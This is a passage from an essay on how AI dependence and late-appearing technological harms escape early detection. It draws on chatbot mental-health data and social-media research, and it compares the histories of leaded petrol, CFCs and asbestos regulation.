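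These experiments mostly tested people within minutes or days. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results do not show a durable loss of skill. An employer would have trouble detecting such a loss, because finished work can improve while the worker's own ability declines. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) illustrates this with data from an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, students did worse in supervised tests on the kinds of problems AI could solve. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to such problems rose by 85%, presumably because students were using AI to answer them.

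### Unwilling to work without AI

People may also refuse to work without AI while they are still able to. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. It paid them to work on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Its second experiment began in August 2025 and has data from 57 developers. More people than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

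This is weak evidence of deskilling. METR attributes the reluctance mainly to developers' belief that AI would make them much faster, and partly to its own decision to cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It also thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks. But an institution that wants to return to working without AI needs employees who will agree to do so, and some may demand higher pay or leave for an employer that lets them use AI.

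### Competition and the choice to wait

An institution may see these risks and adopt AI anyway because its rivals have. Suppose two insurers each earn 10 million a year while both assess claims by hand. If both adopt AI, they compete away most of the savings and each earns 8 million, after allowing for the costs of dependence. If only one adopts, it earns 14 million and the other earns 3 million. Each insurer therefore earns more by adopting, whether its rival waits (14 million instead of 10) or adopts (8 million instead of 3). So both adopt, although both would earn more if neither did.

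Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this dependence reinforces itself. AI speeds up operations, and people then need more AI to keep up. Systems that began by writing emails go on to manage projects, departments and supply chains. Overseeing every decision slows the business down, so managers hand more decisions to AI. Staff lose the skills they would need to take back control, and switching off the AI becomes as impractical as switching off a power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same in war, because a force without AI would be outmatched.

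They argue that this pressure exists but do not measure its strength. It should be weak where no rival can take an institution's work. The benefits agency's claimants cannot go to a competitor, so the pressure on the agency comes from budgets and a legal deadline, which the government and Parliament can change. Pressure should also be weak where a regulator imposes the same limits on all competitors, or where AI adds little. A hospital with doctors like the experienced Norwegian doctors in that trial would have lost nothing, on the trial's measure, by waiting to adopt AI.

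Such exemptions may not last as AI improves. In early 2025, METR found that AI made experienced developers take 19% longer to complete tasks. It later estimated that AI sped up some of the same developers by 18%, with an interval from a 38% speed-up to a 9% slowdown. METR considers the later data unreliable because some tasks and developers are missing from it, and thinks the true gain was probably larger.

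Institutions can also adopt AI because they overestimate what their rivals are gaining from it. In the example, suppose an insurer that adopts alone would earn only 9 million. Each insurer would do best to wait if the other waited. But if either expected the other to adopt, it would adopt too, to avoid earning only 3 million. Such expectations may rest on poor evidence, since METR has found that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable.

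### Individuals, societies and nations

In a position paper, Kim and colleagues describe AI lock-in among individuals, societies and nations, from one person losing skills to a country's infrastructure failing. They want AI safety researchers to prepare for it at each level before the dependence becomes irreversible.

Who can replace a lost skill depends on how widely it has been lost. If one assessor at an agency forgets how to judge a claim, a colleague can take over. If the whole profession has stopped training people, the agency has nobody to hire. A country might still recruit abroad or buy a foreign system, but probably not from a government it is in conflict with.

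The evidence is strongest for individuals, but it is mixed even there. Fan concludes that existing findings don't support claims about whole populations in either direction, because the experiments are small and the large datasets on AI use don't record what people can do without it. For nations, Kim and colleagues rely on scenarios.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that AI safety research neglects deskilling, based on a search of the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, 10 concerned threats to cognition or mental health, and the search found none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss some papers, though, and much of the research on deskilling appears in medical and education journals.

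### Which skills an institution needs

Losing a skill can be harmless. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* notes that gunpowder put archers out of work, and few armies now need them. The Week's *‘Deskilling’* quotes The Atlantic's observation that calculators weakened mental arithmetic but let more people do calculations. Calculators are also easy to check against one another and easy to replace if they break.

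Losing a skill matters when people need it to check the AI system or to replace it. A benefits agency can manage without assessors who add up rent payments in their heads. It still needs people who can tell whether a doctor's letter supports a claim, both to catch the system's mistakes and to do the work if the system becomes unavailable. Perhaps twenty assessors could review a sample of decisions, but replacing the system would take hundreds.

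A second AI system could do some of the checking if it did not make the same mistakes as the first, but someone would have to decide which was right when the two disagreed. An assessor who had read many letters from people writing in their second language might notice that the system was misjudging them, while an officer who had only ever approved recommendations would have little reason to suspect it.

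## Why harms stay hidden until use is widespread

Some harms become visible only after a technology is in wide use, and even an experienced assessor can't detect them for years. In the terms of the Collingridge dilemma, these late-emerging harms delay K, the date at which people know enough to act.

### Slow onset

Some harms take a long time to develop. Diseases caused by asbestos, for example, can take decades to appear. Harms from chatbots may appear much sooner. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, describes a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A safety test that grades one reply at a time could miss this drift, since each reply may look harmless.

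Use of the technology keeps growing in the meantime. If the number of users doubles every d years and harm takes L years to show, then by the time the first users show any harm, the number of users has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d).

If a technology starts with 10,000 users and its harms take five years to appear, it will have 320,000 users by then if use doubles every year. If use doubles every six months, it will have about 10 million.

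The first cases also understate the problem. Of the 320,000 users, only the original 10,000 have used the technology long enough to show harm. If it eventually makes 1% of users ill, doctors will have seen 100 cases, with 3,100 still to come. Ending its use immediately would spare most of those 3,100 people if the illness takes years of exposure, but none if a short exposure is enough.

The number of people using a technology can't keep doubling for long. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by June 2026. That number could double only about three more times before it included nearly everyone in the world. If a harm takes five years to show, most of the growth in exposure may happen before the harm appears.

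### Accumulation to a threshold

Other harms appear only when a total reaches a certain level. CFCs, for instance, damaged the ozone layer by building up in the atmosphere. Something similar could happen to the supply of trained assessors. Suppose ten agencies each send ten trainees a year to the same college, which needs 40 students to stay open. The agencies adopt AI one after another and stop sending trainees. After six have stopped, the college still has 40 students and stays open, but it closes when the seventh stops. A study of any of the first six agencies would have found no effect on the other agencies' training.

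If the seventh agency changed its mind a year later, its ten trainees would not be enough to reopen the college. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) call this property hysteresis, meaning that removing a cause does not necessarily reverse its effect.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

A trial can also miss a harm because it is rare. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. They recommended the statistician Hanley's formula, now known as the rule of three. If none of n people suffers a harm, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

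The rule follows from the chance that a trial of n people has no cases. If each person has a small probability p of harm, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if the true rate were higher than 3/n, at least 95% of such trials would have had at least one case.

A trial of 3,000 people that finds no harm is compatible with a harm rate of up to 1 in 1,000. Among a billion users, that would be a million people. To lower that upper limit to 1 in a million, the trial would need 3 million participants.

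The limit is the highest rate that is still plausible after the trial, and the true rate may be zero. But the rule assumes that the participants resemble later users, that somebody would recognise the harm, and that the trial lasts long enough for it to appear. A three-month trial provides little evidence about a harm that takes five years to appear, however many people take part.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

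A small percentage of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and also about 0.15%, including some of the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The newspaper City AM, in *ChatGPT: OpenAI’s safety upgrade offers an illusion of care*, put the group with possible signs of psychosis or mania at roughly 560,000 people a week. A random sample of 3,000 weekly users would include about two people from that group on average, with a 12% chance of including none.

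These are signs in conversations, not diagnoses. OpenAI warns that a system sensitive enough to find such rare cases will also flag some healthy people. Suppose 100 people in a million have a condition, and a test detects all of them but wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand. It will flag about 1,100 people, of whom about 1,000 are healthy. A less sensitive test would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more of those in trouble, so the true figures could be higher or lower than OpenAI's.

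Even with a perfect count, researchers would not know what caused the symptoms. Some people would have become ill without ChatGPT, and some may have turned to it because they were already ill. It may have helped some of them and made others worse. To separate these groups, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without a chatbot. With this many people, though, even a small effect could matter. If ChatGPT worsened the condition of one in a hundred of the 560,000, that would be 5,600 people a week.

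According to PsyPost, a Danish team searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025 for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with twenty common misspellings. The search found 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences, according to the Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*. The lead researcher, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, told reporters that this was the tip of the iceberg, because the search could find only what staff had written down. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA pueden contribuir al empeoramiento de las enfermedades mentales* (2026) adds that cases rose as chatbots spread through the population. Cases would rise if chatbots do harm, but also if doctors had started asking about them, and Østergaard accepts that causation is hard to prove.

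*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), a second record search, covered a large American medical centre. Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61% of the cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Such patients may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them, but first episodes mostly happen to young people, who may also be more likely to confide in a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that such reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they do.

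### Harms that need many users

Some harms do not exist until many people use the same system. Suppose qualified applicants each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects one in ten of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, one applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If all five use the same AI model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, one in ten is rejected by all five. Each employer could audit its own hiring and find the same 10% error rate in either case.

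An effect on one person can also spread to others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook showed American users a message that let them announce they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among those who received it, and another 280,000 through their friends. A study of the recipients alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

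Social media may also harm the people who stay away from it. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study led by Leonardo Bursztyn in which American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month. But they would pay to give it up if most others on their campus did too. A majority, 57%, would have preferred a world without TikTok. This closely fits the definition of lock-in, since each student stays because the others do.

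Wide use can also give people a reason to repurpose a system. The ministry looking for opposition donors would have had little use for bank statements from a few hundred households, but statements from 400,000 were worth searching. Governments have repurposed population registers in the same way. People redirect new technologies in varied and unpredictable ways, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, so early tests tend to miss these uses.

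### Nobody left to compare with

Once nearly everyone uses a technology, researchers have few non-users to compare with users. METR ran into an early form of this problem when some programmers declined to work without AI.

More than 80% of people in northern Europe already use social media, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to find a group of non-users who represent the general population. A teenager without an account probably differs from other teenagers in several ways, and still spends the day among friends who have one.

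Most experiments on the harms of social media ask users to stop for a while. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains that these experiments test what happens when people quit after years of use, while the worry is about what happens when children start. Participants also usually stop for only a few weeks, and they stop alone while their friends carry on. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a two-week trial of giving up smoking. The participants would become irritable and gain weight, and a naive researcher might conclude that cigarettes are a safe way to stay calm and slim. Short trials can also overstate harm because, as Felton notes, the pleasure of quitting may wear off.

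When a technology launches gradually, researchers can compare people who have it with people who don't have it yet. Facebook reached American colleges on different dates, and economists have used those differences to estimate its effect on students' mental health. AI may offer fewer such opportunities. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, a company can now release a new model to billions of people with a software update.

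### The dispute over social media and adolescents

The mental health of American teenagers has worsened since about 2012, and researchers still disagree about how much of the decline social media caused. In the *World Happiness Report*, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch argue that social media is not reasonably safe for adolescents today, and that its rapid spread in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness.

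After Babel's *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe* includes experimental evidence from an analysis by Lopes and colleagues (2026) of 35 studies with 7,160 participants. Among college-age users, breaks from social media of at least a week reduced symptoms of depression by 0.21 standard deviations and symptoms of anxiety by 0.27. These effects are about as large as those of school programmes designed to prevent depression. Lopes and colleagues estimate very roughly that halving heavy use among adolescents could prevent 8.7% of cases of depressive symptoms.

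Sceptics reply that effects of this size cannot explain such a large decline, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. Pedro (2026), in *Social media and young people’s mental health*, describes a Swedish study that followed more than 3,000 young people for five years. Time on social media did not predict their later mental health once the researchers allowed for differences at the start. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) cites two much larger studies to argue that the alarm is unjustified.

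Geographic differences are also hard to reconcile with Haidt and Rausch's argument. Teenagers use social media about equally in most of the world, but young people's wellbeing has fallen only in Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Among 15-year-olds in 47 countries, the gap in life satisfaction between those with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school was six times the gap between light and heavy users of social media. But belonging may depend partly on social media, so this comparison is only weak evidence against their argument.

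Newer studies suggest that average effects hide differences between people, outcomes and platforms. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports on more than 11,000 American adolescents followed for five years. Compulsive use and depressive symptoms appeared to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls, but compulsive use and anxiety did not. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, describes a 100-day study of 479 Dutch teenagers. Almost 60% tended to feel worse on at least one measure, and better on none, when they used social media more. TikTok and YouTube generally had negative associations, while WhatsApp and Snapchat more often had neutral or positive ones.

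Courts and governments have acted while the harms of social media are still disputed. Australia raised the minimum age for ten platforms to 16 in December 2025. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for addicting and harming a young user, as After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* recounts, and Meta later agreed to a large settlement. The verdict concerned only one plaintiff, so it does not settle whether social media harmed a generation.

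The *World Happiness Report* argues that heavy social media use is an important part of the explanation for the decline in some countries but does not fully explain it anywhere. That seems about right. The evidence that social media harms some heavy users is fairly strong, but the evidence about whole populations is much weaker, largely because the trials change one person's habits at a time. Felton recommends assigning whole groups at random, and suggests doing the same for generative AI. Such a trial might assign AI by school, but it would need schools that had not yet adopted it.

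### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

Sometimes evidence of harm exists but the public cannot see it. In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen released internal Facebook research in which one in three teenage girls said that Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22% said it improved them. A later whistleblower, Arturo Béjar, disclosed a survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users in which 13% of those aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. These surveys cannot prove that Instagram caused depression, but outsiders could have started investigating years earlier if they had known about them.

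Mills Rodrigo blames the companies' deliberate opacity for much of the current ignorance about chatbots and mental health. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its estimates, but it also chose what to measure and when to release the results. Outsiders can find some problems without a company's help. The World Economic Forum's *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?* notes that external researchers discovered racial bias in a medical algorithm, but by then the algorithm was already in use on around 200 million Americans.

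Companies benefit from withholding evidence when regulators insist on proof before they act. Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias propose removing that advantage. As the University of Cambridge describes their proposal, others would need less evidence to start testing remedies if a company obstructs independent research and hides its own safety tests.

### Which harms remain

Harms that appear early tend to disappear, because developers correct them or customers refuse the product. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay almost immediately in 2016, after it began posting misogynist and white supremacist remarks. Slow and hidden harms don't prompt these responses early on, so they make up a growing share of the harms that remain.

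Suppose a new technology has 100 faults, of which 80 appear within a year and 20 take a decade. If its makers fix 72 of the early ones, 28 faults remain, 20 of them slow. The technology is now much safer, but the share of its faults that are slow has risen from 20% to 71%. A good record over the first few years is therefore weak evidence about slow harms. It also isn't evidence that slow harms exist, since a technology may never have had any.

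People can sometimes find a harm before use is widespread by looking for it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that discrimination by machine-learning systems has been less severe than the research literature might have led readers to fear, because researchers demonstrated the bias early and developed ways to reduce it. The claim is hard to test, since nobody can observe what would have happened without that work.

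### How wide use speeds detection

Wide use can also reveal harms sooner, which is one argument for adopting a technology and learning from experience. If a harm affects one user in 10,000 each year, appears at once and is easy to recognise, investigators might need 30 cases to be sure of it. Collecting those cases would take 30 years with 10,000 users, but about 11 days with 10 million.

A company can then correct the fault for everyone at once. After updating its model in 2025, OpenAI estimated from live conversations that the rate of replies falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80% where users showed emotional reliance. OpenAI set those standards itself, and the clinicians who rated replies for it agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, such conversations are so rare that OpenAI could hardly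 have measured them in a small trial.

About 30 people suffer the harm before anyone is sure of it, whether that takes 30 years among 10,000 users or 11 days among 10 million. If a remedy then takes another year, one more person suffers in the smaller group and 1,000 more in the larger. The difference grows if the harm is slow to appear. If it took five years, the larger group would already have about 5,000 cases on the way when the first one appeared.

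The reply is therefore strongest for harms that are rare, quick and easy to recognise. Adding users does not make a slow disease develop faster, and it leaves fewer non-users to compare them with. It also does not expose a secret use. If the benefits agency doubled its number of claimants, the other ministry would have twice as many bank statements to search, but no claimant would be more likely to find out.

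## Leaded petrol, CFCs and asbestos

Leaded petrol, CFCs (refrigerant gases) and asbestos (a fireproof mineral fibre) were useful industrial products that spread round the world and did serious harm. Their histories are long enough to date most of the steps from first sale to withdrawal, which helps to separate the time people took to discover each harm from the time they took to act on it.

In the table, a warning counts as credible if someone with relevant expertise gave a specific reason to expect harm, and proof counts as strong if it should have convinced most specialists.

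| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Asbestos |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First wide sale | 1923 | 1930 | 1879 |
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1974 | 1898 |
| Strong proof | 1979 | 1987 | 1930 |
| First major restriction | 1973 | 1978 | 1931 |
| End of use | 2021 | 2010 | continuing |
| Years from sale to warning | −1 | 44 | 19 |
| Years from warning to restriction | 51 | 4 | 33 |
| Years from restriction to end of use | 48 | 32 | 95 so far |

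Some of these dates are debatable. Britain's 1931 asbestos rules only limited dust in certain factories, so the first major restriction could instead be Iceland's 1983 ban, which came 85 years after the first warning. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop making CFCs for most uses, but rich countries had stopped by 1996.

Governments did not always wait for strong proof. They restricted leaded petrol six years before it and CFCs nine years before it.

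### Leaded petrol

In 1921 chemists at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead prevented engine knocking, which happens when fuel in the cylinder explodes at the wrong moment, according to Chemistry World. Ethanol also worked, but nobody could patent it. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison. In October 1922, four months before sales began, a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that lead from exhausts could endanger the public.

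In 1924 five workers died and dozens more went to hospital after making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Its sellers suspended sales the next year while a government committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. After about seven months the committee found no good reason to prohibit leaded petrol. It added that wider use might create dangers its short study could not detect, and asked the government to keep investigating.

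The government left that work to the industry. For about four decades the leading researcher was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati relied on money from General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl, which sold the additive. Kehoe found lead in nearly everyone and concluded that the body naturally contains some and that it does no harm below a threshold. He held that anyone who disagreed should have to prove him wrong.

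The geochemist Clair Patterson disagreed. While trying to measure tiny amounts of lead in rocks, he had found that lead from the air contaminated his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people naturally would. Kehoe had been comparing exposed people with other exposed people, because almost everyone had been exposed. Patterson used the past as his baseline instead, and old layers of Greenland ice later confirmed that the air had once contained much less lead.

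Patterson's work did not show that ordinary exposure made anyone ill. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman provided the best-known evidence of harm in 1979, using children's milk teeth, which store lead for years. Needleman's team compared 58 children whose teeth had high lead levels with 100 whose levels were low. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests, after adjustment for family differences. No parent or doctor could have noticed such a small loss in one child. Critics later accused Needleman of misconduct, and a federal inquiry found errors but no misconduct.

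By then the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had begun the phase-out, ordering refiners in 1973 to reduce the lead in petrol by stages. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 an appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a serious risk without certain proof of harm. Carmakers also had reason to want unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they were fitting to meet limits on other pollutants. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters. A complete ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles followed in 1996.

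Other countries took much longer. According to UNEP (2021), the UN's environment programme, 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. Innospec, which made the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying it. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports UNEP's estimate that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year. That figure comes from a model and is much less certain than the fall in blood lead. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

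### CFCs

Thomas Midgley, who had led the work on leaded petrol, also developed CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) for refrigerators around 1930. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. CFCs reacted with almost nothing, so they did not burn, and small leaks did not harm people who breathed them.

The same stability made them dangerous elsewhere. CFCs drift in the lower atmosphere for decades without breaking down, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains. When they reach the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), and then a loose oxygen atom frees it to start again:

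Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Because the chlorine survives each round, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

A careful regulator in 1930 would probably have approved CFCs, and rightly, given the evidence at the time. Even in 1973, the scientist James Lovelock, who had detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, saw no conceivable hazard in them. The following year, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out from laboratory chemistry that CFCs could destroy ozone, before anyone had observed a loss. The UN's weather agency issued its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO, 2025), and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

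In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning each spring. Before 1979 nobody had measured less than 220 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead. NASA gives the lowest values as 194 in 1979, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, on 16 September 1987, while aircraft were still collecting the measurements inside the hole that firmly linked the loss to chlorine.

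Countries phased out CFCs faster than leaded petrol or asbestos, partly because substitutes were available. Sprays could use other propellants or a pump, and chemical companies could develop new refrigerants once they expected a market. Households also bore little of the switching cost, because they could keep their old refrigerators until the machines wore out.

CFCs also had few producers. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply but earned only about 2% of its revenue from them, and it could sell the replacements. Ethyl depended much more on its lead additive, and asbestos mines had nothing else to sell. Poorer countries received help with their costs under the treaty, and still do. In November 2026 governments agreed on 695 million dollars for 2027 to 2029, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

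The ozone hole was also an unusually clear signal. Satellites could map it, and it could not be blamed on anyone's diet or poverty. But it cannot explain the American ban on CFC sprays, which came seven years before the hole was reported. The CFC case combined all these advantages, so it cannot show which mattered most.

Ending production did not quickly end the harm. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level only by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. The hole's size also varies with the weather. In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years, though NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, reports that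 it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, as Reimann (2026) explains. Negotiators expected about 0.5% of this material to escape and its use to decline. Instead, use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

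### Asbestos

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Quebec in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths among workers at one factory. By 1918 some North American insurers were refusing to sell life insurance to asbestos workers.

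In 1930 a British government study of 363 asbestos workers found that about a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Most of those with at least 20 years in the trade had it, but few recent recruits did. Britain issued dust rules the next year, but they covered only some kinds of manufacturing, so they did not protect the builders and shipyard workers who cut and fitted the finished products.

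Asbestos also turned out to do more than one kind of harm. Richard Doll linked it to lung cancer in 1955. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 33 cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, and some of the patients had only lived near a mine. Mesothelioma usually appears 30 to 40 years after exposure. World production kept growing until the late 1970s, so people who breathed the dust then were still falling ill in the 2010s. Britain had about 2,500 mesothelioma deaths a year in that decade, although it had stopped importing the most dangerous types of asbestos decades earlier.

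More than 60 countries have now banned asbestos, but Russia, Kazakhstan and China still mine it. A ban also leaves existing asbestos in place. Mondaq's *EPA's 2024 Asbestos Ban Paused As Fifth Circuit Grants Abeyance* (2025) lists insulation, flooring, cement sheets and tiles among thousands of products that can contain it. Removing asbestos can release fibres that were harmless inside a wall, so owners often seal it and leave it there.

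Asbestos has been particularly hard to ban in the United States. The EPA tried in 1989, but in 1991 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down most of the rule because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would fail. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type still used there. Some producers have up to 12 years to comply (Rodgers, 2026, *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge*). Eight chlorine plants still relied on asbestos when the EPA announced the ban (The Independent, 2025, *EPA will revisit Biden-era ban on the last type of asbestos*).

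Under a new administration, the EPA said in June 2025 that it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped the plan the next month after an outcry (Star Tribune, *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban*). Industry groups continued to challenge the rule as too strict, while unions and health campaigners challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because none of the groups had proved that the rule injured them or their members. The ban stands, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, 2026).

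That question matters for other chemicals. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *ADAO Returns to the Fifth Circuit to Defend the Science* (2026) records a government lawyer saying at the asbestos hearing in June that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was unclear when it could ban any chemical. In September 2026 a different panel of the same court threw out the EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent, after a ten-year regulatory process.

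### Unknown harms and ignored harms

Each delay was due partly to ignorance and partly to a failure to act. One rough way to separate the two is to estimate how much of each product's time in use came before people knew of the harm. That share depends on whether a credible warning counts as knowledge or only strong proof does.

| Share of years in use | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Asbestos |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
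| Before the first credible warning | 0% | 55% | 13% |
| Before strong proof | 57% | 71% | 35% |

CFCs fit the information problem in Collingridge's dilemma best. Nobody had a good reason to suspect them for 44 years, and the first restriction came four years later. Asbestos fits it worst, because most of the history of its use came after people had learned that it was deadly, and the largest quantities were used late. This was a failure of power, since those who knew and could have acted did not bear the harm. In 1935 the president of one American asbestos company wrote to another company's lawyer that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better.

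Leaded petrol is harder to classify. Its makers had received warnings and seen workers die, so Rob De Jong of UNEP was too generous to them when he called it a mistake from the start, "even if people may not have known it at the time". But they did not know that exhaust fumes would lower children's test scores, since nobody showed this convincingly until the 1970s. The power problem made this information problem worse. The companies paid for most of the research, and the government did not do the studies its own committee had requested, which is partly why the ignorance lasted.

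The European Environment Agency (EEA), an EU body, has published two large collections of such histories. The first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), covers 14 cases, including asbestos and CFCs. Harremoës, Gee and colleagues asked each contributor when the first credible warning came and what the authorities did about it. According to the EEA's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, the preface concluded that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. The asbestos case strongly supports this conclusion, but the CFC case hardly supports it at all.

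### Cases chosen because they went wrong

The choice of cases partly determined that conclusion. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes, says that most cases in both are "false negatives", in which warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. Such a collection leaves out harms that nobody foresaw and warnings that people heeded in time and then forgot.

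Not all the contributors were neutral, either. Needleman co-wrote the second volume's chapter on leaded petrol. A participant in a dispute may remember the early evidence as clearer than it looked to others, though this doesn't make the chapter wrong. The editors of the first volume tried to limit hindsight by asking contributors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

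These histories can therefore show how long a society may take to act when a harm is real. Estimating how often new technologies turn out to be harmful, or how often early warnings are right, would also require counting false alarms, which these histories don't include.

### Counting false alarms

The 2001 volume's editors looked for false alarms and invited industry to suggest some, but found none they considered good enough to include. The editors suggested a few for later study, such as the millennium bug, a fault that people feared would stop computers on 1 January 2000. Most computers kept working, which could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the repairs succeeded. Many successful precautions leave the same doubt about whether they were needed.

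In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
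|---|---:|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 |
| No regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Action against one risk created another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The critics wrongly listed some large risks as false alarms, including the destruction of the ozone layer and asbestos in schools. Hansen and Tickner classed both as real.

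Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their numbers don't support so strong a claim. Of the 32 cases with a clear verdict, four were false alarms, or about 13%. If all 32 unclear cases were also false alarms, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. The true share is probably somewhere between, but the rules made it hard to classify a case as a false alarm, since disagreement among scientists usually put it in the unclear group. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

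A real risk can also be too small to justify the rule against it. Monosodium glutamate is among the 28 real risks, but few people would consider it as serious as asbestos. Some false alarms may never be discovered, because once a regulator has banned a product, nobody has much reason to pay for studies showing it was safe.

### What caution costs

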